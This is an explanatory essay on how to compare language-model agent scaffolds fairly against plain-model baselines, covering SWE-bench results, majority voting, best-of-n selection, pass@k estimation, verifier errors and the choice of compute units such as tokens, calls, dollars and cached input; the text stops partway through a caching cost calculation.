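# Fair baselines and compute matching when comparing agent scaffolds

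## What does it mean to say that a scaffold beats a plain model?

An agent scaffold is the software around a language model: its starting instructions, the tools it can call, the code that manages its memory, and the program that decides when to call it again. Researchers and companies often report that a new scaffold beats the plain model, usually by comparing their scores on a standard set of tasks. These scores mean little unless the reader knows what instructions and tools the plain model had and how much computation it got.

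### Models, loops and scores

A language model takes in text and produces more text one token at a time, where a token is a word or piece of a word. At each step it computes a probability for every possible next token, and the program running it draws one, which is called sampling. The draw depends on a setting called temperature. At zero the program takes the most likely token, and at higher settings less likely tokens come up more often. The same question can therefore get different answers on different occasions. *AI Agents That Matter* (Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues, 2024) points out that this happens even at temperature zero.

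In a single call, a model takes a prompt, returns an answer and stops. Hugging Face's glossary, *Harness, Scaffold, and the AI Agent Terms Worth Getting Right* (2026), says that a model on its own has no loop and no memory between calls. Its output can include a request to run a command, but another program has to run it. That program creates a loop by adding the result to the prompt and calling the model again. The command is an action, the result is an observation, and the two alternate until the model signals that it has finished or the budget runs out. *From Question Answering to Task Completion* (Guo, Hao and colleagues, 2026) uses this closed loop to distinguish an agent from a single call, and defines an agent as a model plus a harness. "Harness" is mostly a synonym for "scaffold", although the Hugging Face glossary uses "scaffold" for the instructions and tool descriptions and "harness"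 for the program that runs the loop.

A benchmark is a fixed collection of tasks with a way of grading them. Anthropic's guide *Demystifying evals for AI agents* defines a task as one test with defined inputs and success criteria, and a trial as one attempt at a task. The pass rate is the share of trials that succeed. Differences between pass rates are measured in percentage points, so going from 67.0% to 71.5% is a gain of 4.5 points, though it is a relative increase of almost 7%.

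### One bug, three plain models

"Plain model" can mean a single call, or several sampled calls whose answers are combined by a fixed rule such as a majority vote. It can also mean a minimal agent, which is the model in a simple loop with one or two tools, typically a command line. Any of these is a reasonable baseline for multiple-choice questions, but in software repair the choice of baseline largely determines the result.

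*SWE-bench* (Jimenez, Yang and colleagues, 2023), the standard repair benchmark, contains 2,294 tasks drawn from real bug reports and feature requests in 12 popular Python projects. The system under test receives the report and the project's code as it stood before the human fix, and must produce a patch, a file stating which lines to change. The grader applies the patch and runs the project's tests. The task counts as solved only if the tests that used to fail now pass and the ones that used to pass still do.

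*What skills does SWE-bench Verified evaluate?* (Brand and Denain, Epoch AI, 2025) describes one of these tasks, an easy bug fix in the algebra library sympy. The human fix touched five lines, and the annotators judged that it would take an experienced engineer less than fifteen minutes. But the sympy tasks in SWE-bench come with 1,666 files and 678,000 lines of code on average, and a single call receives only what is in its prompt. If the prompt holds just the bug report, the call cannot search for the faulty function or open the file that contains it. The model has to guess what the code looks like or, at best, recall it, since sympy is public and was probably in the training data. Sampling ten calls does not supply the missing code. A minimal agent can use ordinary shell commands to search for the function by name, print the file, change the five lines and run the tests.

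Someone can put the files a plain model needs into its prompt. Jimenez and colleagues chose the files with a keyword search, but with a limit of 27,000 tokens, the search found none of the needed files in almost half of the tasks. Claude 2, their best model at the time, solved 1.96% of the tasks with this search and 4.8% when they supplied exactly the files that the human fix had edited.

Those models are long out of date. *The Limits of Long-Context Reasoning in Automated Bug Fixing* (Raju, Ji and colleagues, 2026) reports a more recent comparison that uses the same model both ways. It tested GPT-5-nano, a small OpenAI model, on 100 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, a subset of 500 that human annotators had checked. The model solved 31% in a minimal agent with only a command line, and none in a single call with a 64,000-token prompt that included all the files it needed. Formatting errors probably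 explain part of that gap, because many of the single-call patches from the models tested had wrong line numbers or edited files that did not exist. An agent that makes such a mistake gets an error message and can try again, while a single call has only one attempt.

A score of 31% on a hundred tasks is uncertain because the sample is small. A 95% confidence interval expresses this uncertainty as a range, computed by a method that would capture the true value in 95% of repetitions. For 31 successes in 100 tasks, the usual approximation gives a range of about 22% to 40%. The same model scores 34.8% on the full set on the public leaderboard, which is well inside that range. The difference between 31% and zero is far too large to be luck, but if another agent scored 35% on the same hundred tasks, its lead might well be due to chance.

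*Putting It All into Context* (Jiang, Ruan and colleagues, 2025) reports a result that points the other way. Gemini 1.5 Pro, a Google model built for very long inputs, solved 38% of SWE-bench Verified with the whole environment in its prompt and no tools, against 32% for carefully tuned scaffolds. This is compatible with Raju and colleagues' finding, since the model and the prompting both differ. But together the two results make it hard to defend "one call" as a well-defined baseline, because the baseline depends on who fills the prompt and with what.

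The minimal agent avoids some of this because the model searches for information itself. The maintainers of SWE-bench run every model in the same command-line loop for this reason, and they deliberately do not tune the loop for higher scores. But the loop still involves design choices, and they warn that results from its first and second major versions may not be comparable because the second changed how the program receives the model's commands.

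The gains from a scaffold look much smaller against a baseline of this kind. *SWE-agent* (Yang, Jimenez and colleagues, 2024) reports a score of 12.5% on SWE-bench with an interactive agent, compared with 3.79% for the best single-call result in the table of Jimenez and colleagues. That is a large improvement, but the comparison doesn't show what a bare command line would have scored. The Center for AI Safety's *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro* includes that baseline, on a successor benchmark. The largest GPT-5.4 configuration scored 50.5% with a command line alone and 54.7% in Codex CLI, OpenAI's own coding agent, a difference of 4.2 points. If the baseline had been a single call without the files, nearly all of the 54.7% would have appeared to come from the scaffold.

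Both benchmarks have known defects. OpenAI stopped using the checked subset, SWE-bench Verified, in February 2026. *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (OpenAI, 2026) gives contamination as a reason, meaning that material from the tasks has entered training data. OpenAI recommended SWE-bench Pro instead, but has since estimated that about 30% of its tasks are broken. When two scaffolds run the same model on the same tasks, these flaws distort the difference between their scores less than either score alone, but they do not cancel out. For instance, a memorised fix helps most when the system cannot look at the code.

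### Splitting the gain

Suppose a scaffold spends some budget B on each task and reaches a pass rate S. Call the pass rate of one plain call P₁, and let P(B) be the best pass rate that the plain model can reach when it spends the same budget B without the scaffold's design. Then

S − P₁ = [P(B) − P₁] + [S − P(B)]

The scaffold's gain over one call to the plain model equals the gain from giving the plain model a larger budget, plus a remainder due to the scaffold's design. Sajjadi Mohammadabadi (2026), in *PACE*, states this identity for systems of several cooperating agents, but it holds for any scaffold because P(B) cancels. Separating the two parts requires measuring P(B), and a report that gives only S and P₁ lacks that measurement.

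Averages over two small models and seven benchmarks, from Choi, Zhu and Li (2025), in *Debate or Vote*, show what can happen when somebody does the measuring. One call scores 67.0%. A debate, in which five copies of the model answer and then revise after seeing one another's answers, scores 71.5%. Anyone who stopped there would report a gain of 4.5 points for debating. But a plain majority vote over five independent answers scores 74.7%. Put the vote in the place of P(B) and the sum reads

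4.5 = 7.7 − 3.2

Spending more on the plain model was worth 7.7 points, and the debate gave back 3.2 of them (3.1 before rounding).

The vote is only a stand-in for P(B), the best way to spend the budget on the plain model. If a better way than the vote exists, the true remainder for the debate is even lower. The vote also used fewer calls than the debate, because it only counted the answers that the five copies gave before debating. This strengthens the verdict, since the vote won despite using fewer calls. Had the debate won, the verdict would have been weaker, because the extra calls could have explained the whole gain. The result can also depend on whether the budget is measured in tokens, dollars, calls or time.

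The identity also shows why "plain model" has to be defined first. GPT-5-nano reached 31% in its loop, against zero for one call. If P(B) stands for many single calls, it may well stay near zero at any budget, and almost all of the 31 points are then attributed to the design. If P(B) stands for a minimal agent, the loop is itself the baseline, and none of the gain is attributed to the design. Both definitions are valid, but the first tests whether a model needs tools at all, while the second tests whether it needs anything beyond them. For his own framework, Sajjadi Mohammadabadi gives both sides the same models and tools, which seems right whenever the claim is about how a scaffold organises the work.

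### What else can differ

A confound is a difference between two systems, other than the one under test, that could produce the result by itself. The scaffold may use more computation than the plain model, as in the debate experiment, which compared five copies of the model and two rounds of revision with a single call. It may get more attempts. Brand and Denain note, for example, that some SWE-bench scaffolds generate several solutions and then select the best one. Its developers may have spent far more time adjusting it to the benchmark than working on the baseline's prompt. The company that sells it may have chosen the tasks. It may also be introduced together with a new model, which makes it impossible to tell which of the two raised the score.

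Taking the baseline from someone else's table introduces more differences, most of them invisible. The Decoder, a news site, reports tests by Epoch AI in which one model's score on GPQA Diamond, a set of science questions, moved between 74% and 80% depending on configuration. That spread is wider than the 4.5 points in the debate example. Three popular testing libraries set the temperature to 0, 0.5 and 1.0 respectively. Epoch AI concludes that such differences make any two scores on the same benchmark hard to compare.

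### Why somebody is comparing

These differences are not faults in every comparison, but a researcher who wants to know what causes a gain has to remove them all. That means using the same model, tools, tasks and budget, tuning the systems comparably, and changing one thing at a time. Dollars are an awkward unit for this purpose. Kapoor and colleagues, who separate scientific evaluation from purchasing, point out that prices fall over time and that some developers enjoy economies of scale, so a result in dollars does not stay accurate.

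Someone buying a system for daily use needs to know its price and its accuracy on work like their own, but not whether that accuracy comes from clever design or repetition. Gundlach, Brown and colleagues find cases where switching from a general-purpose scaffold to a specialised one gives the same accuracy at about a hundredth of the cost. Substitutes for price can mislead buyers. Kapoor and colleagues cite a chart from the French developer Mistral that measured cost by active parameters, the part of a model used in each computation. On that chart, Mistral's Mixtral 8x7B appeared to cost about the same as Meta's Llama 2 13B, but one provider was charging twice as much for Mixtral.

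Other people want to know the most a model can do, whether to forecast progress or to judge what a system might do if misused. They welcome heavy tuning, and the risk for them is a scaffold that fits the model badly. DeepSeek R1-0528 solved 30.3% of the tasks that Raju and colleagues gave it in a minimal loop, and 33% with the tools that Brand and Denain used. DeepSeek itself reported 57.6% with a scaffold called Agentless. Brand and Denain found that some models often failed to call the tools at all, which ended the attempt, so a low score in their set-up can reflect trouble with the tool format more than an inability to fix bugs. Epoch AI significantly upgraded that scaffold in February 2026, according to its *SWE-bench Verified* page. The 57.6% score is the best of these estimates of what R1-0528 could do, but it is weak evidence that Agentless is the better design, because different teams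 ran the scaffolds and DeepSeek had the most reason to tune.

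## How do best-of-n and self-consistency work, and what can they not do?

The majority vote that beat debate in Choi and colleagues' experiment is called self-consistency. It is one of two standard ways to use a larger budget with a plain model. The other is best-of-n, in which a selector scores several independent answers and the program keeps the top one. Neither requires any design beyond repetition, so researchers often use them to estimate P(B), the best score the plain model can reach on the scaffold's budget. Wang, Jain and colleagues (2024), in *Reasoning in Token Economies*, found that self-consistency often beat more elaborate strategies when both had the same budget. The strength of these baselines depends on the tasks and, for best-of-n, on the selector.

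### Two ways to use repeated samples

The voting procedure comes from *Self-Consistency Improves Chain of Thought Reasoning in Language Models* (Wang, Wei and colleagues, 2022). A chain-of-thought prompt gets the model to write out its reasoning before it answers. The program samples several responses at a temperature above zero, so that the reasoning varies, then ignores the reasoning and returns the most common final answer. The hope is that correct reasoning tends to reach the same answer, while mistakes lead to different ones. With 40 samples, PaLM-540B, a large Google model of the time, went from 56.5% to 74.4% on GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems. The baseline was one response generated by always taking the most likely token, so the comparison was between 40 calls and one.

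Best-of-n also starts with n independent answers. A selector scores each one, and the program returns the answer with the highest score. The choice of selector matters a great deal. In *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code*, Chen, Tworek and colleagues (2021) tested Codex, an OpenAI model for writing programs, on HumanEval, a set of 164 short Python problems with tests. One sample from their best version solved 37.7% of the problems. When they drew 100 samples and kept the one whose tokens the model had rated most probable on average, the score was 44.5%. When they used the tests to choose among the samples, it was 77.5%. Both 100-sample results came from the same model, so the selector accounts for the whole difference of 33 points.

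### What pass@k measures

The 77.5% is a pass@100 score. Pass@k is the probability that at least one of k independent attempts is correct, whether or not anyone could tell which. If each attempt at a task succeeds with probability p, all k fail with probability (1 − p)^k, and therefore

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k

In practice p is unknown. The obvious way to estimate pass@k is to draw n samples, count the c correct ones and use c/n in place of p, but this estimate is too low on average. Suppose a task has p = 0.5, so its true pass@2 is 75%, and we estimate pass@2 from two samples. Both samples fail a quarter of the time, which gives an estimate of 0%. Exactly one succeeds half the time, which gives 75%, and both succeed a quarter of the time, which gives 100%. The average estimate is 62.5%.

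Chen and colleagues use a formula without this bias. It gives the share of all possible sets of k samples, chosen from the n, that contain at least one correct sample:

pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

Here C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k things out of n. In the two-sample case, the estimate is zero when both samples fail and 100% otherwise, so its average is 75%, the correct value. Chen and colleagues drew 200 samples per task to estimate pass@k for k up to 100, then averaged the results over tasks.

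Both formulas require independent attempts. *Beyond Pass@k* (2026) criticises evaluations that treat the test cases in a single submission as separate attempts. An agent that reads its earlier failures before trying again doesn't make independent attempts either, so p changes from one attempt to the next and the first formula doesn't apply.

### When more votes lower the score

Suppose a model answers half the tasks in a benchmark correctly 80% of the time and the other half 30% of the time. Each task has only one possible wrong answer, as with yes-or-no questions. A vote of three is right when at least two of the samples are right, which has probability p³ + 3p²(1 − p). That comes to 89.6% on the easy tasks and 21.6% on the hard ones, or 55.6% overall. The same calculation for other numbers of samples gives this table:

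| Samples | Vote, easy tasks | Vote, hard tasks | Vote, all tasks | Pass@k, all tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80.0% | 30.0% | 55.0% | 55.0% |
| 3 | 89.6% | 21.6% | 55.6% | 82.5% |
| 5 | 94.2% | 16.3% | 55.3% | 91.6% |
| 7 | 96.7% | 12.6% | 54.6% | 95.9% |
| Very many | 100% | 0% | 50.0% | 100% |

Voting pushes each task towards whichever answer the model gives more often. If the model's success probability is 0.8 on easy tasks and 0.3 on hard ones, going from one sample to three raises accuracy by 9.6 points on the easy tasks and lowers it by 8.4 on the hard ones, so the average rises slightly. From three to five, the gain is 4.6 points and the loss is 5.3, so the average falls. With seven votes the model does worse than with a single sample. *Are More LLM Calls All You Need?* (2024) gives the conditions for this rise and fall. It happens if the two probabilities add up to more than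 one, as they do here, and hard tasks make up a large enough share. If the sum is below one and hard tasks are few enough, average accuracy falls first and then rises.

The last column counts a task as solved if any of the samples is correct. On a hard task, five samples contain 1.5 correct answers on average, which is usually enough for pass@5 but too few to win the vote. To score 91.6% in use, a system would have to recognise the correct answer whenever it appeared. Without a way to do so, it scores 55.3% with the same five samples.

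A similar split appears in real benchmarks. In *When Self-Consistency Backfires*, Bahuguna (2026) drew 64 answers to each of the 198 questions in GPQA Diamond from two small models without special training for long reasoning. Voting raised Qwen2.5-7B's overall score from 34.2% to 36.9% but lowered its chance of a correct answer on 56.6% of the questions. Llama-3-8B's overall score rose from 27.3% to 31.3%, though its chance of a correct answer fell on 65.7% of the questions. Both overall scores rose because large gains on a few questions outweighed the losses on many others. The 80/30 example, in which the overall score falls, therefore shows a possible outcome and doesn't predict the result on a given benchmark.

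Knowing in advance which questions to put to a vote would help. Someone who knew the answers and chose the best number of votes for each question could have raised Qwen's score to as much as 48.6%, although Bahuguna estimates this figure is four or five points too high because the same samples were used both to choose the number of votes and to score the result. A rule that stopped after eight answers if at least three quarters of them agreed, and otherwise took all 64, saved samples but did not improve accuracy, scoring 36.8%.

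For questions with two possible answers, Liu (2026) describes a check in *Two Calls, Two Moments, and the Vote-Accuracy Curve of Repeated LLM Inference* that needs only two samples per task, on a set of tasks with known answers. A vote of three is certain to beat one call if pairs with exactly one correct answer are more than twice as common as pairs with none. In the 80/30 example those shares are 37% and 26.5%, so a gain is not guaranteed, and the actual gain is only 0.6 points. The shares are uncertain when the set of tasks is small. Liu also observed a model with lower single-call accuracy overtaking another after voting, so a ranking based on single calls may not hold once both systems vote.

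### Verifiers and their mistakes

A verifier is anything that judges a candidate answer, and an oracle verifier is always right. With an oracle, best-of-n attains the pass@n score. Formal proof checkers come close to being oracles, since any proof they accept is correct, but most tasks have only a test suite, a second model acting as judge, or no verifier.

In *Large Language Monkeys*, Brown, Juravsky and colleagues (2024) tested ways to choose an answer without an oracle. They drew 10,000 answers per problem from Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small Meta model, on 128 problems from MATH, which is harder than GSM8K. Between 100 and 10,000 samples, the share of problems with at least one correct answer rose from 82.9% to 98.44%. They then chose answers by majority vote, by the scores of a reward model (a model trained to rate answers), and by a vote weighted with those scores. Over the same range,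 the most that any of these methods raised the share of problems answered correctly was from 40.50% to 41.41%, or about one problem.

Majority voting discards a correct answer that appears only once in a thousand samples, but a good judge might select it. Brown and colleagues read 105 responses that had reached the correct answer on GSM8K and found the reasoning valid in over 90% of them, even on problems that the model rarely solved. A better judge could have used that reasoning as evidence.

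Test suites have a different weakness, which is that they accept some wrong programs. Suppose each sample is correct with probability p, wrong but accepted with probability f, and never rejected if correct. A system that resamples until the tests accept a program will return a correct one with probability p/(p + f). Taking more samples makes it more likely that the tests accept a program, but doesn't change this ratio. In the 80/30 example, suppose the tests are weak on a fifth of the tasks of each kind and accept the wrong answer as well as the right one. On those tasks the system always keeps its first sample, so it stays at 55%. Five samples then score 84.3% overall instead of 91.6%, and no number of samples can raise the score above 91%.

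Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024) measured this cap in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*. They used the original tests from HumanEval and MBPP, a similar collection, to choose among the samples, then checked the chosen programs against much larger test suites. Weaker models produced more programs that passed the original tests but failed the larger suites. Even with unlimited samples, many of these models were less accurate than a single sample from GPT-4o, then a leading OpenAI model.

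Stroebl and colleagues also tried penalizing mistakes. When the penalty for accepting a wrong program was four times the reward for accepting a correct one, the best number of attempts was five or fewer for all four models in that experiment, even with no penalty for computation. This is because the first few attempts solve the easy tasks, so later attempts go to hard tasks, where a program that passes the tests is more likely to be wrong. The size of the effect varied a lot between models, and the researchers could not explain why. They used tests written by people, and they note that such tests are rarely available in practice. Tests written by a model may reject correct programs as well as accept wrong ones.

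When a system can keep sampling, a wrong rejection mostly leads to extra attempts, but it can still distort a benchmark. Brown and colleagues found that for 35 of 122 problems in CodeContests, a collection of competitive programming problems, the tests reject solutions that the collection lists as correct. They also found inconsistent test results on 11.3% of the problems in SWE-bench Lite, a subset of SWE-bench. Inconsistent tests give a system with 250 attempts many more chances of a lucky pass than a system with one, although the results changed little when Brown and colleagues removed those problems.

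Where there are no tests, a scorer can weight the votes. *Inference Scaling Laws* (2024) proves that weighted voting has a higher accuracy limit than plain voting if the scorer rates correct solutions higher on average. More recent evidence suggests that a model's own signs of confidence are too weak for weighting to help much. *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices* (Althoubi, 2026) tested seven weighting methods on eight open-weight models and five benchmarks, using signals such as token probabilities and response length. None of the 280 combinations was significantly better than a plain vote of eight samples after correction for multiple comparisons, and the weighted and plain votes chose the same answer 98.5% of the time. A separately trained judge may do better, as may discarding doubtful samples before the vote, which Althoubi did not test.

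### Shared mistakes

Voting fails on the hard tasks in the 80/30 example because they have only one possible wrong answer. If the 70% of samples that are wrong were spread evenly over ten answers, each would get 7% of the votes and the correct answer would win with 30%. How much voting helps therefore depends on how often a model makes the same mistake.

Althoubi measured this with two Qwen3 models whose reasoning mode can be turned on or off, so the model itself stays the same. With reasoning on, two wrong answers to the same problem were more likely to match in all ten comparisons (two model sizes on five benchmarks). For the smaller model on MATH-500, a set of 500 MATH problems, the probability of a match rose from 0.379 to 0.509. Several of the individual differences could be chance, but it is hard to explain by chance why all ten went in the same direction. Reasoning also made the models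 wrong less often, so there were fewer problems on which a vote could pick a wrong answer. The two effects roughly cancelled in the overall scores.

High agreement can therefore be misleading. For *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (Ding, 2026), 53 people on a graduate computer science course wrote their own prompts and drew 50 answers to each assigned question. At least 80% of gpt-4.1's answers agreed in 77% of the GPQA Diamond results, and in 48% of those cases the majority was wrong. Many of these errors recurred across different people's prompts. In an exploratory check, Anthropic's smaller Claude models chose the same wrong answers as OpenAI's models more often than expected by chance, so the errors of different companies' models may be less independent than one would think. The students had not recorded the exact model versions, but Ding's smaller rerun with a fixed version found the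 same high agreement and the same 48% accuracy.

When a plain model's samples share mistakes, one call that reasons for longer may be a better use of its budget than a vote. *Attention Tax, Handoff Tax* (2026) compares the two in a mathematical model with equal budgets. Parallel samples do better when the correlation between their failures is 0 or 0.2, and longer thinking does better when it is 0.5 or 0.8. This result is theoretical, and real models may not follow it closely. But if a model keeps repeating the same mistakes, a vote may understate P(B), so it would be sensible to also measure a single call with a larger reasoning allowance.

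### Answers that nobody can count

A vote requires answers that a program can compare, such as numbers or option letters. Wang, Wei and colleagues say that self-consistency applies only to problems with a fixed set of answers, unless someone defines what it means for two longer texts to agree. Software patches, for example, can fix the same bug with different code in different files, so ten correct patches might be ten different texts with one vote each.

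One workaround is universal self-consistency, which *Cost-Effective Agent Harnesses for Abstract Reasoning and Generalization on ARC-AGI-1* (2026) describes as replacing the vote with a model's judgement of which answers are consistent. This extends self-consistency to essays and plans, but it adds the judge's errors and the cost of running it. The paper's own scaffold, for a set of visual puzzles, tests candidate programs on each puzzle's worked examples and groups programs that predict the same result. Comparing programs' behaviour is more reliable than comparing text, but it works only when there is something to run.

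Agents raise a further difficulty because they produce a series of actions. Sethi (2026), in *Don't Overthink It*, had a small model vote on each action in 30 simulated household tasks, where the program listed the permitted actions at every step. The success rate was 36.7% with either one or eight calls per step, while the average number of calls per task rose from about 6 to 47. On 50 GSM8K problems, the same model improved from 78% to 84% with eight votes. Sethi suspects that the model was too weak to plan several steps ahead, in which case more votes on single steps would not help. That remains a guess, because the study used one 3-billion-parameter model and few tasks. Votes would also be harder to count for free-form actions such as shell commands.

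### What repetition buys with recent models

The 18-point gain on GSM8K in 2022 is a poor guide to newer models. Loo (2025), in *Self-Consistency Is Losing Its Edge*, tested two Google models with up to 20 samples. On HotpotQA, which requires combining facts from several documents, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite gained 0.4 points between one sample and 20, or one question out of 250. On MATH-500 its accuracy improved up to about ten samples and dipped after 15. The stronger Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 98% on MATH-500 with one sample, 99.2% with three and 99.6% with 15. Token use grew almost in proportion to the number of samples.

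Loo concludes that self-consistency has become wasteful on problems of this difficulty, which seems right for someone paying the bill. But Gemini 2.5 Pro's improvement from 98% to 99.6% removed four fifths of its remaining errors, and it had little room to improve further on this benchmark. Loo also didn't use a plain vote. A second model read the responses and picked the most consistent answer, and the dip after 15 samples may come from that model or from chance.

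Althoubi ran into the same problem of interpretation. On MATH-500, going from one sample to eight added 1.1 points for reasoning models and 3.5 for the others, but the reasoning models started from much higher scores. Voting removed a quarter of the remaining errors in both groups, so the smaller point gain doesn't show that it is less useful for reasoning models. On the four other benchmarks, where scores were further from the ceiling, voting removed 16.3% of the remaining errors for reasoning models and 9.1% for the others. Voting therefore still helps reasoning models, at least the open-weight ones of up to 32 billion parameters that Althoubi tested. These and the Gemini 2.5 models are well behind the leading models of late 2026.

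Voting over only a few samples can lower accuracy. *Batch-of-Thought* (2026) reports that a vote over three runs of a simple agent lowered its accuracy by 2.5 points on GPQA, at about triple the cost, and by 0.2 points on Winogrande, a test of commonsense reasoning. The paper attributes this to sampling noise and says that reliable gains often take 10 to 40 samples. That may be true on some tasks, but the 80/30 example suggests that more samples would lower accuracy further where the model is usually wrong. Voting over three runs did raise the accuracy of a more elaborate pipeline, in which the system reflects on its answer.

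A vote with one fixed number of samples is therefore a weak estimate of P(B). Plotting the vote's accuracy at several sizes up to the scaffold's budget takes little extra compute, because the smaller votes can reuse samples from the largest. The best size should be chosen on separate tasks, since choosing it on the test tasks would favour the baseline.

### The same verifier and the same number of submissions

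A scaffold could simply submit up to five answers to the benchmark's grader, stopping when one passes. In the 80/30 example it would score 91.6%, against 55% for a single call. The 36.6-point gain comes entirely from using the grader to decide when to stop, not from the scaffold's design. A fair comparison therefore gives both sides the same verifier and the same number of graded submissions.

Matching the cost does not achieve this. Brown and colleagues ran three models in the same scaffold on SWE-bench Lite and compared their prices:

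| Model | Attempts per task | Tasks solved | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Instruct | 5 | 29.62% | $10.80 |
| GPT-4o | 1 | 24.00% | $39 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 1 | 26.70% | $51 |

The DeepSeek model scored higher and cost less, but it had five graded submissions per task and the others had one. The result is useful to someone who already has tests that recognise a correct fix. Someone with a new bug and no such tests would have to choose among the five patches, and the table doesn't show how well that would work. The same applies to the paper's best-known result, in which the DeepSeek model rose from 15.9% with one attempt to 56% with 250, beating the best single-attempt score at the time, 43%.

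The rule's requirements depend on how the scaffold chooses its answer. If the scaffold can run visible tests while it works, the plain model's samples should go through those tests too, as in the retry baselines that Kapoor and colleagues ran on HumanEval. If a model judge picks the scaffold's final answer, the baseline needs the same judge, and the judge's calls count towards both budgets. The grader then scores one answer from each side. If the aim is to measure what a system can do in k attempts, the grader scores k answers from each side, and the report gives pass@k for both.

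The tests that select an answer should also differ from the tests that grade it. If they are the same, every wrong program that passes selection also counts as a success. Stroebl and colleagues point out that using the original HumanEval tests for both purposes would have hidden the failures they found.

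## What should be held equal, and how is it counted?

A researcher who gives the plain model the same verifier and number of submissions as the scaffold must still match their computation, and has to choose a unit for measuring it. Researchers use tokens, calls, dollars and seconds. These measure different things, so a baseline that matches a scaffold in one unit may have far less than the scaffold in another. A debate between copies of one model is a good example because its computation is easy to work out.

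### One debate, five different baselines

Suppose K debaters answer a question over T rounds. In each call a debater reads a prompt of c tokens and writes an answer of ℓ tokens, so an independent sample, which is one such call, costs c + ℓ tokens. The debate takes KT calls. From the second round on, each debater also reads the latest answers of the K − 1 others, which happens in (T − 1)K of the calls. The number of tokens in the whole debate is therefore

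KT(c + ℓ) + (T − 1)K(K − 1)ℓ

Dividing by the cost of one sample gives the number of independent samples that use as many tokens as the debate:

k = KT + (T − 1)K(K − 1)r, with r = ℓ/(c + ℓ)

Here r is the share of a sample's tokens that the model writes. Sajjadi Mohammadabadi derives this formula in *PACE* and treats k as the smallest pool of samples that a debate has to beat. Five debaters over three rounds use as many tokens as 15 + 40r samples. If the prompt and the answer are equally long, r is 0.5 and the debate uses as many tokens as 35 samples, so a baseline of five samples, one per debater, would get a seventh of the debate's tokens.

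With prompts and answers of 400 tokens each, this debate reads 22,000 tokens and writes 6,000. In August 2023 OpenAI charged 3 cents per thousand tokens that GPT-4 read and 6 cents per thousand that it wrote, which comes to $1.02 for the debate and 3.6 cents for a sample. Samples are cheaper still if the provider bills a shared prompt only once when a user requests several answers to it. The matching baseline depends on the unit:

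| What the baseline matches | Number of samples |
|---|---|
| Number of debaters | 5 |
| Model calls | 15 |
| Tokens written | 15 |
| Dollars, prompt billed for every sample | 28 |
| All tokens, read and written | 35 |
| Dollars, prompt billed once | 42 |

The formula also depends on what the debaters read. If they reread every message from earlier rounds, including their own, the second term becomes ½K²T(T − 1)r and the same debate counts as 52.5 samples. The difference grows quickly with the number of rounds. With five debaters and ten rounds, the debate would count as 140 samples if they read only the previous round and more than 600 if they reread everything. When Sajjadi Mohammadabadi ran a debate with five debaters and three rounds, it used 19,571 tokens, about 22 times the 874 used by one sample. He therefore advises measuring r from the logs.

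### What each unit leaves out

Counting only independent samples leaves out the compute used after the first answers. This favours debates and any other scaffold that keeps working on its answers. In Choi and colleagues' experiment, the debate had this advantage and still lost to the vote.

Counting model calls includes the later rounds, but a call that reads a long conversation counts the same as a short call, so this measure favours scaffolds that pack a lot into each call. *Reasoning in Token Economies*, which compares budgets in calls, tokens and dollars, describes the number of calls as a rough guide that is useful mainly because a researcher can fix it in advance.

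Thinking tokens are the reasoning that a model writes before its answer. Tran and Kiela (2026), in *Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning*, match their systems on this unit and exclude prompts and final answers from it. This unit suits the question of how best to organise a fixed amount of reasoning, but it leaves out everything the calls read and the messages that agents write for one another. It therefore favours multi-agent systems over a single call, because they can do part of their reasoning, uncounted, in those messages.

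Total tokens cover all of this. Wang and colleagues prefer this unit because it reflects both time and money and doesn't inherently favour any company's model. But it counts all tokens equally, whether the model reads or writes them and whether they are new or repeated. This penalises agents with long histories, which reread the same text at every step. A token from a small model also counts as much as one from a large model, so the unit is most useful when both systems use the same model.

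Floating-point operations, the individual arithmetic steps of a computation, allow comparisons between models of different sizes. Processing one token takes roughly two operations for each parameter the model uses. Outsiders can't calculate this for most commercial models, because the companies don't publish the sizes. A model can process the tokens of a prompt together but has to generate its answer one token at a time, which takes longer for about the same arithmetic. Operation counts don't include this extra time, so they favour systems that generate a lot of text.

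Elapsed time can mean the sum of all the calls' durations or the wait until the answer arrives. The 15 calls of the debate above take about as long as three, because the debaters in each round can work in parallel. Thirty-five independent samples can run at once and take only as long as the slowest. Repetition therefore adds almost no waiting time, while an agent that works step by step adds to the wait with each step. Elapsed time also varies with the provider's hardware and load, which makes it hard to reproduce. *What Moves the Pareto Frontier in Tool-Using Agents?* (Simhadri, 2026) left it out of the main comparisons because the logs did not record it consistently.

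Tool and verifier calls add little to the total in any of these units. Running a test suite, for instance, adds only the tokens in its output. Matching tokens therefore favours scaffolds that test their answers often. Sajjadi Mohammadabadi counts tool and verifier calls separately.

### Repeated text and cached tokens

Most of the tokens an agent reads are repeated, because the program resends the instructions, tool descriptions and history at every step. Suppose an agent takes 40 steps, and its prompt starts at 1,000 tokens and grows by 1,000 at each step. It reads 820,000 tokens, of which only 40,000 are new.

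Providers avoid most of the repeated work with prompt caching, which stores the computation for a prompt and reuses it when a later prompt begins with exactly the same text. *Silent and Costly* (2026) puts cached input at roughly a tenth of the standard price. At that rate, the 40-step agent's input costs as much as 118,000 uncached tokens, about a seventh of the raw count. Caching on this scale is not unusual. *Context Has a Price* (2026) reports that 94% to 98% of the input tokens in its agent runs came from the cache, and cites 95.6% for 8,058 sessions with the commercial coding agents Claude Code and Codex.

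A raw token count thus overstates the cost of a long-running agent relative to short independent calls, by an amount that depends on the model. *Don't Break the Cache* (2026) found that the best of several caching methods for each model cut the cost of long agent tasks by 79.6% for OpenAI's GPT-5.2 and 78.5% for Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5, but only 41.4% for Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro.

Caching can even make an agent that uses fewer tokens more expensive. Some scaffolds delete old material from the history to keep the prompt short. But the cache works only up to the first change in the text, so everything after the deletion loses its discount once. Let c now stand for the price of a cached token as a fraction of the full price. *Context Has a Price* calculates that removing B tokens saves cB on each of the R remaining calls, while the S tokens after the deletion cost an extra 1 − c each.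 The deletion pays for itself only if

RcB > (1 − c)S

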